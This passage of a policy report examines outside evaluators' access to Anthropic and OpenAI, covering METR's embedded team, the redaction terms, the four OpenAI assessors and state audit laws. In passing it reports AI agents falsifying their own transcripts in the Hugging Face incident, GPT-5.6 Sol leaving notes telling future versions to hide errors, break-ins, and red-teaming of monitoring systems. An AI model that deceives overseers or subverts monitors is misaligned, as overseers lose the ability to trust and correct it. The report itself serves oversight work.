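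Several proposals would give the public more influence. NTIA's *Independent evaluations* raises the question of whether evaluators sought the views of workers, consumers and affected communities, including after a system was in use. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* presents a wider range of perspectives as one of the main reasons for using outsiders. Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* aims for a market in which private reviewers work towards "democratically-rooted outcomes". This could give reviewers a public standard without requiring the public to read the evidence, though much would depend on who defined the outcomes.

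Affected groups could have the most influence before a review starts, when they could help choose its questions without seeing confidential safety data. Later, a few of them could join the panel that interprets the findings, in a stronger position than lay members of research ethics boards have had.

Using several evaluators would also help, as the Forum recommends in its letter, but only if they differ. Suppose that each of three evaluators has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they use the same methods and assumptions, the chance could be close to 20%. For three organisations with the same funders and former colleagues, it may well be closer to 20% than to 0.8%. To get a real second opinion, a developer could include a university team or a group with a different view of which risks matter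 most.

Each evaluator should then publish its own conclusion. If they wrote a joint report, they would have to negotiate a text all three could sign, and a legislator might never learn that one of them had thought the model too dangerous to release.

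## METR inside Anthropic

Six days before the Forum published its conditions, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside his company. In an essay of 12 September 2026, he argued that they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman made a matching pledge for OpenAI within days, and Reuters quoted OpenAI saying assessors should have "editorial independence".

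People at METR had earlier suggested placing an employee inside a developer to observe how it worked. They thought developers' reluctance to share information limited outside oversight more than METR's lack of staff did. In early 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and METR reported several new weaknesses in March. The exercise covered only some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. The employee-level access the Forum wants would also let evaluators follow up on unexpected problems.

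### From the pledges to a contract

In late September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the signatories did not specify how the evaluations should work, so each developer had to negotiate terms with the evaluators it chose.

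These talks went less smoothly than the pledges suggested. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. Reuters did not name its sources, so readers cannot tell which side they were on or what changed Anthropic's position in those three days.

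The companies worried that embedded evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have company employees observe the evaluators. This might prevent leaks, but an engineer who thinks the company's monitoring is poor is unlikely to say so in front of a colleague. Another proposal was to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. There are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, so this rule could leave very few people able to compare companies. Reuters' later report on the final terms mentions neither proposal.

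Anthropic told Reuters that it was inaccurate to say it sought significant control over publication in all of its discussions. It said that in current talks with evaluators it had worked with before, the reviewers controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what to publish. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while those firms learned how its models operate. This is consistent with the anonymous sources' account, because Anthropic was describing its current position and the sources agreed that the position had recently changed.

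### What METR can see and publish

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic could not publish all its safety evidence, so it wanted evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it did and to share their evidence and reasoning with the public.

Reuters reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, adds that Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks (risks that a model will pursue aims its developer did not intend). This should help METR learn things that nobody wrote down. But after OpenAI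 dismissed three safety researchers, Anthropic's employees might want a written promise that the company will not punish them for these conversations.

Accounts differ on how Anthropic protects customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. CNA's early wire report *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says Anthropic can remove this information from METR's reports, as does UA.News. The later Reuters report says METR cannot access it at all.

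Whether METR can read documents it may not quote could matter a lot after an accident. Suppose Anthropic's lawyers commission an analysis of why a model escaped a test. If METR can read the analysis, it can still tell the public whether the analysis changed the conclusions. Otherwise, METR can say only that the company withheld something. Having lawyers run investigations could then keep awkward findings from a company's evaluator, even if the company brought the lawyers in for ordinary legal reasons. Anthropic could avoid this problem by having engineers write a separate factual account that METR may read.

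Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and safety practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. METR had less freedom in its earlier reviews, including one it published five days after the announcement, because Anthropic could have blocked them entirely.

METR had set out its own proposals on 14 October. It wanted developers to let evaluators interview staff privately, publish their assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. It told Reuters that its report on Anthropic would describe the scope and limitations of its work. Reuters mentions no deadline for Anthropic to finish its redactions. This is a potentially serious gap, because a warning about a model loses much of its value if the company takes three months to edit it and releases the model in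 the meantime.

### Three tiers of evaluator

METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a system that Anthropic is still developing.

| Tier | What the evaluator can examine | What it can publish | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A narrow question | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | Its findings without approval, subject to redactions it can publicly challenge | None reported |
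| 3 | Almost what an employee doing similar work can see | Much the same as in tier 2 | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. A careless sentence in such a review could help someone build a weapon, so Anthropic has good reason to check the text. But it could remove such a sentence without having power over the whole review. Under the first tier's terms, Anthropic could stop SecureBio from publishing a finding that a model was more dangerous than Anthropic claimed, even though that finding would not tell anyone how to make a pathogen.

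Anthropic's explanation that new evaluators need time to learn about its models is also less convincing for SecureBio, which had already published a pilot review of the previous risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the current review. That gives SecureBio a reason to avoid upsetting the company while it decides how critical to be. Anthropic would weaken this incentive if it published a rule in advance, such as giving evaluators more access and freedom to publish after two reviews without a leak.

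Anthropic has announced that the review involving SecureBio is under way, so journalists can ask why if no review appears.

### Faculty's commercial position

In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. The companies had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. The planned work includes evaluating models, attacking them to find weaknesses, and assessing whether they behave as intended. In October, Anthropic said its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage and gave those evaluators less access and less freedom to publish.

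METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but Faculty is a commercial business. If Anthropic pays Faculty directly, Faculty has the same reason to want another contract as an auditor paid by its client. Faculty's parent company, Accenture, also has an interest in Anthropic's success. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group to sell services built on Claude, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. A report that Claude was unsafe could make those services harder to sell.

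Anthropic's test of independence is that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture takes in tens of billions of dollars a year, so it could probably lose Anthropic's business without much trouble. The Forum's conditions also rule out other significant business with the developer, so Faculty might pass Anthropic's test but fail the Forum's.

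Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters, "Evaluators are only useful if people can trust what they report." Publishing the value of the contract and Accenture's other business with Anthropic would help people decide whether to trust the evaluators' reports. A large consulting firm could still be useful for repetitive testing that METR's small team has no time to do, especially if METR could check the original results.

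### What METR has published since October

METR published its most detailed work on Anthropic on 5 November. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the project was separate from the embedded evaluator programme and had begun well before it, according to ETV Bharat. The arrangement also let Anthropic redact any non-public information from the results, a much broader right than the one it announced in October.

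The project still gives some idea of what METR can do inside the company. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

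Access to unreleased models' scores helped METR reach this conclusion. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at public models could argue that ability had jumped once and the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The internal scores made that argument hard to believe.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public August risk report with the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differed. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private report, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a speedup above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

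Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but it made the company sound more certain than it was. A reader might take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean a factor of 1.3 and conclude there was plenty of time to prepare. Checking this kind of wording takes little technical work once a reviewer has both versions. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR publish the comparison.

Anthropic kept considerable control over the project, however. It could decline individual requests for information, although METR found its access better than expected. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving models and making them safe. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there is no sign that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. But the public would probably like to know how that power is divided, and a company that can drop checks midway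 could use this control to stop one that was starting to go badly.

METR disclosed the cancellation. It also disclosed that the evaluator who had discussed a job with Anthropic received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the evaluator's work. These disclosures help readers judge the report but cannot replace the missing check.

Any inquiry into the Claude break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July would probably be a harder test of the October agreement. Anthropic has given up its veto on several subjects, including incidents, so METR could publish criticism of the company's conduct as well as the models' behaviour. The agreed questions for METR's investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident did not cover OpenAI's conduct. METR's late-November list of updates contains no report on the Claude break-ins, but this is weak evidence that none existed,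 since the list also omits METR's main study of 5 November.

### How a disputed redaction would work

According to the redaction statement in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The missing material included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how much Anthropic's methods had improved, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

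Anthropic might not be able to justify all of these cuts under the October terms. Take the bottlenecks, the things that could stop research from speeding up further. Imagine that METR drafts this passage for a future report:

> A shortage of computing power limits progress. Staff expect to remove this limit within six months with a new model design that needs half as much computing power to train.

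Anthropic asks METR to remove both sentences because they reveal model architecture. METR accepts that competitors could learn something from the claim about halving the computing power. But it thinks the rest is a forecast about the pace of research, so Anthropic should let it publish a shorter version: "Staff expect the main limit on progress to disappear within six months."

Anthropic refuses, so METR cannot publish even the shorter version. METR can still say publicly that Anthropic removed a passage about bottlenecks and cited architecture as the reason. It can add that it thinks most of the passage was not about architecture, and that the passage strongly influenced its forecast.

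The public would learn that METR had relevant evidence and disagreed with the cut, but not whether the limit was likely to last six months or five years. A legislator would want to know that before deciding how quickly to act. METR might also have to keep its objection vague. It reported in November that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing sensitive information.

The example also depends on how Anthropic defines its categories. The press reports give examples of the categories and may not list them all. Anthropic said it made its cuts in November because the material could help competitors move faster. If one category covers anything that could do so, Anthropic could remove the whole passage without breaking the rules. Publishing the exact definitions would reveal no secrets and would let readers judge how narrow the categories are.

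Because METR has the right to object, a weak excuse would embarrass Anthropic, but Reuters mentions nobody who can settle a dispute between them. They could appoint an expert in advance, bound by the same confidentiality rules, to read any disputed passage and decide within ten working days. The expert could also require a compromise, such as replacing "within six months" with "within a year".

According to Brinsa, most but not all of METR's team supported the conclusion that Anthropic was moving about twice as fast. Because most of the best evidence is missing, readers also have little basis for deciding whether the majority or the dissenters were right.

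### Whether six people are enough

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, backed by decades of established practice. He expected METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents while trying to design their own tests.

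The November project gives a rough idea of how much they could cover. METR needed two and a half people for 11 weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, to study one question. Six people working 46 weeks a year would provide 276 person-weeks, enough for about ten such projects. That would be respectable if METR could choose the most important questions, but it would not cover every new model, incident and change to Anthropic's safeguards. The estimate also assumes that the six people spend all their working time on projects at Anthropic.

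METR can use AI to get through more documents, as it did in the Hugging Face investigation, though that investigation showed that AI summaries can contain many errors. It also has money to hire more people, having reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But Anthropic would still have to let any new staff in, and the developers METR assesses compete with it for the same researchers.

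Six people can do useful work if readers do not mistake it for a full audit. A public list of what METR examined, sampled and did not look at would help. METR could also choose some records at random. If 5% of the company's incident files contained a serious problem, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one such file (1 − 0.95^60). The six could probably read 60 files carefully, but they would need a complete list to draw the sample from.

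### Who can end the arrangement

Reuters does not report a minimum term for METR's access or who can end it. Anthropic owns the laptops and the building, so it could probably shut METR out within minutes, even if doing so breached their contract. METR can also leave, but it would then lose the evidence it needs for its next report.

Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who runs the company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR acknowledged the same pressure in November, when it noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. A public split with METR would also embarrass Anthropic, which has presented the arrangement as proof that it wants to be publicly accountable. But Anthropic could instead answer fewer of METR's requests or invite it to fewer meetings, which outsiders would find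 much harder to notice.

A fixed two-year term would protect METR better, particularly if Anthropic could end it early only for a stated reason, such as a leak. METR should also have the right to publish a final report after it leaves. Companies could withdraw from the Frontier Risk Report without the public finding out, but Anthropic has publicly named METR this time, so people would probably notice if METR's work there ended altogether.

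### What METR owes the public

METR has promised to describe the limits of its work openly, and breaking that promise would damage its reputation. But members of the public are not parties to METR's agreement with Anthropic, so they probably could not enforce it unless its terms gave them that right. Someone injured by a model after METR called the risk low might try to sue METR for negligence, but would face the doubts Cardozo raised in *Ultramares* about liability to strangers.

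State attorneys general can act against charities that misuse their assets. That power would help if METR's managers spent donations on themselves, but it is poorly suited to dealing with a report that is too favorable to Anthropic.

The agreement could create a stronger duty without making METR liable to everyone. For example, it could require METR to tell a named government office within a few days if it found evidence of an imminent catastrophe, whether or not Anthropic agreed. Reuters describes what METR is allowed to publish but reports no such duty to warn. If METR decided not to disclose a serious danger, the public would have no obvious way to force it to.

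## Four outside assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI took two months to turn its September pledge of employee-like access into signed agreements. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company's first step, on 22 September, was a plan for outside assessments that named no partner and set no access terms. The plan's four priorities were keeping assessors independent, scientific rigour, security, and clear responsibilities. Sam Altman had promised evaluators desks, badges and laptops, but in the plan OpenAI said only that they might come into its offices for the most sensitive work.

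The plan did improve the timing of reviews, because outsiders would assess models during training and not only before a launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued for this a week later. Tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo went further than OpenAI's plan by calling for access equivalent to an employee's.

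On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators, which it calls "assessors": Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The company said the work supported its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. California had just sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

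### What each assessor will examine

The terms in this table come from OpenAI's announcement, which thezvi quotes at length, and from the assessors' descriptions. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from partway through training. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its responses.

| Assessor | Question | Duration | Access | Audience and publication |
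|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and approved staff | The public, in two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internal workings reveal about problems in training? | Continuing | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns |
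| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce misbehaviour that its tests and monitors missed? | A first phase on one run; a second assessment is still under discussion | Samples of checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | The public; OpenAI says assessors can publish their findings |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests, and what do they leave out? | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and approved staff | The public, except for results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

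Apollo has the broadest question. It will look for "subversion", a model's attempts to weaken the mechanisms that keep it or its successors under control. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives an example from OpenAI's earlier research, in which GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised future versions of itself to hide errors from users.

OpenAI and Apollo agreed on four claims for Apollo to check:

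1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert controls.
2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any subversion.

Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and another on the remaining three. Each claim needs different evidence. Training records can show whether a model earned rewards for deceiving its monitors, but only logs of daily use inside OpenAI can show whether a model tried to deceive them there.

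METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is examining, but OpenAI chose the run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that this arrangement was "less expansive" than the alignment assessment METR had proposed. METR had wanted to survey misbehaviour broadly, including by analysing incidents inside the company. According to Mother Jones, METR had also said that assessors should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Starting with the largest run is sensible because it probably produced one of OpenAI's most capable models. But even if METR finds nothing wrong with that run, readers will learn little about OpenAI's other runs.

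Transluce will check the tests instead of the models. This could be valuable because a flaw in a test can affect every model that OpenAI checks with it. However, Transluce cannot tell the public about results for models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is the kind of model that was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

Goodfire differs from the other three because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to fix problems in training. thezvi thought this looked a lot like contract work. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but in Pitkin's terms this is closer to benefiting the public than to representing it. Goodfire would count as a fourth independent check only if it published findings that readers could use to judge OpenAI.

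### The working rules

OpenAI says it developed its protocols with input from the assessors. Before each assessment, OpenAI and the assessor agree on its scope, including what the assessor will examine and with what access, resources and safety arrangements. Apollo's access covers particular claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information within the agreed scope if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has promised not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

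That promise is hard to enforce, because a finding can be both embarrassing and commercially sensitive. A fixed scope also makes it harder to follow up on surprises. In the Hugging Face investigation, the reviewers learned only on their third visit that agents had falsified their own transcripts. An assessor who finds something similar in a model outside the agreed scope would need OpenAI's permission to pursue it.

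Assessors work in a controlled environment. Apollo's team must use OpenAI's equipment, and the team's formal conversations with OpenAI staff are recorded, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). OpenAI had tried a stricter arrangement in the summer, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its AI monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that both researchers were accompanied on site and that their OpenAI devices stayed in the building.

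These precautions make it harder to carry secrets to a rival. But a company can usually see what people do on its own computers, so OpenAI may be able to tell which leads an assessor is following. Assessors also need to finish checking their evidence before they leave, as the Hugging Face reviewers found.

Discussions with staff have tighter limits. OpenAI decides the list of employees Apollo may interview about confidential matters, although Apollo can suggest names. If someone not on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

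The choice of interviewees can determine what an assessor hears. Suppose that 100 people worked on a model and five of them know about a serious problem. If Apollo interviewed ten people at random, it would have about a 42% chance of reaching at least one of the five. With 30 interviews, the chance would be about 84%. If OpenAI picked the interviewees, the chance could be zero, even if managers chose them for innocent reasons such as seniority or free time. OpenAI could let assessors choose some interviewees at random from everyone who worked on the model.

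Conflict-of-interest disclosures are especially important for these assessors. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information cited by thezvi, and Goodfire turned it down. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on several studies, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). One stress-tested OpenAI's training methods for preventing scheming, so Apollo may now have to judge the results of methods it helped examine. METR could disclose whether the Hugging Face investigator who is married to a board member of OpenAI's nonprofit is involved in the new work.

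None of these ties should automatically exclude an assessor, but readers need to see them alongside the findings. A cooling-off period, such as a year's wait before an assessor could join OpenAI, would address temptations that disclosure doesn't remove, though it might discourage some recruits.

A disclosure period before publication gives the company time to correct errors, request redactions and fix any weakness the report would reveal to attackers. The summer exercise ended on 11 August, and METR and Redwood published their summary on 22 October, more than ten weeks later. OpenAI said that by then it had patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it was using. Ten weeks may be reasonable for a report about security flaws, but it would be a long time to hold back a finding that staff had skipped a test. Infobae found no announced date for Apollo's final report, and OpenAI may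 have moved on to another model by the time it appears.

Assessors also have more freedom to discuss redactions than they had in the summer exercise. OpenAI received a 61-page report on it, but the public got a broad summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had cut. Under the November terms, Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and how well readers can assess them.

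### What happens when an employee mentions a skipped test

According to thezvi, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, which is called an attestation, or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule is reasonable because employees can misremember events or know only part of the story, and they may speak more freely if an offhand remark will not go straight into a public report.

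In a hypothetical case, an engineer tells an Apollo assessor that her team was running late, so it skipped a planned test of whether a new model tries to disable its monitoring. Her colleagues are already using the model.

If OpenAI confirms this, Apollo can report it as a fact. Readers would know that the team skipped the test and that OpenAI admits it, so the company would find it awkward to deny later. But wording such as "The team postponed one evaluation" might be accurate and still leave readers unaware that staff were using an untested model. OpenAI could also ask Apollo to redact confidential details, such as how the test worked.

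If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo presumably could not describe the skipped test, because its only source is the engineer. The report might say that OpenAI declined to confirm a fact about testing, and that Apollo therefore could not conclude that strong tests had failed to bring out subversion. A reader would know that something was missing and roughly which claim it affected, but not whether the engineer was mistaken or OpenAI was protecting a trade secret or avoiding embarrassment.

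But OpenAI's refusal to confirm a remark doesn't mean the remark is false. Suppose, for illustration, that employees make 100 remarks of this kind and 80 are true. If OpenAI confirms half of the true ones and none of the false ones, it will refuse 60 times, and a reader who takes every refusal to mean that the employee was wrong will be mistaken in 40 of those cases. It would therefore help if OpenAI had to state whether it disputed a fact or considered it confidential.

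Third, Apollo may find proof, such as a log entry showing that the team cancelled the test. It can then publish the finding without an attestation. OpenAI may still ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence behind a conclusion, so the log entry might not appear. Readers would know that the team had skipped the test, but might have to take Apollo's word for the evidence.

Such proof could be hard to find. OpenAI selects which test results it supplies, so a missing result might mean that nobody ran the test or that OpenAI left the result out. The team may have discussed the decision on Slack, the company's internal messaging system, which assessors cannot search. If the skipped test involved a model outside the agreed scope, Apollo might have no records to check.

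All of this assumes the engineer speaks up. If she is not on OpenAI's list, the assessor has to involve the company before discussing the test with her, so she would first have to reveal herself to her employer. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute about sharing information, she might reasonably decide to keep quiet. The final report would then mention neither the skipped test nor a refusal to confirm it, and readers would have no reason to suspect a gap.

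### Apollo's dispute with OpenAI

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained publicly about the access his team was getting. He said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" the company had intended to give. Chen said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still under way.

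According to Infobae, Chen said assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused. Chen and Meinke may have been describing the same offer, with Chen emphasising the size of the run and Meinke emphasising how little of the agreed question it covered.

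Records from one reinforcement learning run could help Apollo check whether that run rewarded subversion, but no number of them could show whether models had attempted subversion during internal use. Chen's word "initial" leaves open the possibility that OpenAI would supply logs of internal use for the second report. Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, concluded in a memo that the access was "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". It thought Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

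An assessment agreement needs a procedure for settling such disagreements. OpenAI and Apollo had not settled this one before Meinke went public. A good procedure would set a deadline for answering requests and name someone outside both organisations to decide whether a refusal fits the agreed scope. Without a deadline, a company could use up much of a four-month assessment by negotiating, even if it never refused anything outright.

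Apollo's main leverage is its right to talk about its own working conditions, which it calls "meta-transparency." It describes OpenAI's agreement to this as an essential part of the pilot. Chen's complaint suggests that OpenAI would rather Apollo waited until the talks had ended to use this right. But limits on access are easier to fix while the work is going on. The Hugging Face reviewers received most of their transcripts only after they had noted in a draft report how many were missing.

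### Reactions to the programme

Many of the objections are that this programme falls short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that the assessments were very narrow in scope and that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. She pointed out that none of them could read Slack, and questioned how anyone could be called an employee if they had no Slack access and could talk only to approved colleagues. Transluce itself said its pilot did not offer employee-level access, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

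Slack messages could be important to assessors because they can show who objected to a decision and what deadline the team was trying to meet, while formal safety documents record what the team decided. Messages also contain personal and legal matters that assessors have no reason to read, so OpenAI could let them search only the channels about the models they are assessing.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that in many cases the company also approves each member of an assessor's team. Some vetting is sensible before anyone sees unreleased models. But an unlimited right of approval would let OpenAI reject a researcher for criticising the company, so it would be better to limit the grounds to security and conflicts of interest. Mother Jones also objected that OpenAI had set different terms for each assessor. This is partly justified, because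 someone reviewing tests needs different records from someone studying a training run. There seems to be less reason for the publication rules to differ as much as the access does.

Another gap, which thezvi noted, is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He considers such checks an evaluator's primary function. By contrast, METR's agreement with Anthropic lets METR publish findings about Anthropic's safety practices and incidents. OpenAI's assessors could all do their work well and still not learn whether managers had ignored warnings, as employees said managers did before the Hugging Face incident.

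The three dismissed safety researchers argued that OpenAI's structure would make it easy for the company to hide whatever it wanted. All three saw the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise of employee-like access. Mikita Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI, he had watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. Given Altman's promise, he had asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", and nobody had a good answer. The researchers are in a dispute with OpenAI and have reason to judge it harshly. But they worked there while it was negotiating with outsiders, and Apollo's complaint two weeks later was consistent with Balesni's account.

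OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors over time and share what it learned. The industry has indeed not agreed on a standard, but the AI Evaluator Forum had published its five conditions two months earlier, and METR had set out its own proposals in October. OpenAI could have explained which of these it rejected and why.

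Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". Her statement and much of the criticism can both be true, because an assessor can have deep access to a training run without having access to the conversations in which staff decided what to do about it.

Even some critics thought the pilot was worthwhile. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had let them in voluntarily. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin called METR's assignment extremely narrow but considered the four collaborations a reasonable first step. Their support is justified, because outsiders will see training records they could not have inferred from a finished model. In September, SecureBio had only four days with Astra before its release, whereas Apollo has four months.

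A narrow assessment could still do harm if OpenAI used it to suggest that outsiders had checked the whole company. Apollo's right to explain the assessment's limits should make that harder, provided that journalists and legislators read the explanation along with the findings. OpenAI and Transluce intend to begin a second assessment in early 2027, which will be an early test of whether access deepens. It is supposed to cover more models and include information about how test results influence decisions to release them.

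## Audits and inspections required by law

METR and OpenAI's four assessors see confidential safety data because a company agreed to show it to them. A law can instead require the company to show it and specify in advance who reads the findings. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to enact such a law for AI developers.

Without a law, companies can agree to outside review but leave its terms undecided, as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI did in the White House Accord of 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can sue a company for ignoring it. President Trump could still pressure a company, for instance through government contracts, but whether he did would depend on his priorities at the time.

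### Three attempts at an audit law

Legislators of both parties backed the Illinois law, SB 315, which passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The governor signed it on 6 July. The law goes further than earlier ones in California and New York by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

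California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September, CIO Dive reported. Under SB 813, the state will set criteria for "independent verification organizations" and designate those that meet them. The bill's text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), does not require any developer to hire one or undergo an audit. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a broader proposal, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

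The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to have an annual audit much like the one in Illinois, and would also require the very largest to have continuing assessment by a government-licensed verifier.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER bill: annual audit | FRONTIER bill: verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have a review | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, from 2028 | Nobody | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
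| Who may carry it out | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | A registered auditor, from 2029; the state can also designate specialist verifiers | Same as Illinois | An organisation that the Commerce Department has licensed |
| What the reviewer judges | Whether the developer followed the law's safety rules and its own framework | Whether the company has the controls it needs to comply with state law | Whether the developer followed its own framework | Whether the developer's safeguards are good enough |
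| Who gets the full report | The developer | The audited company | The developer and the Commerce Department | The developer and the Commerce Department, at the same time |
| What the public gets | A summary and a redacted report | Information about auditors, but no audit reports | A summary and a redacted report | A summary and a redacted report |
| How trade secrets stay secret | Redactions, and limits on copying and note-taking | The law does not require publication of audits | Same as Illinois | Redactions that officials can contest, and confidentiality rules for the verifier |
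| Penalty for the developer | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | None | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Penalty for the reviewer | None | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general | None | Loss of licence |

### Checking a company against its own promises

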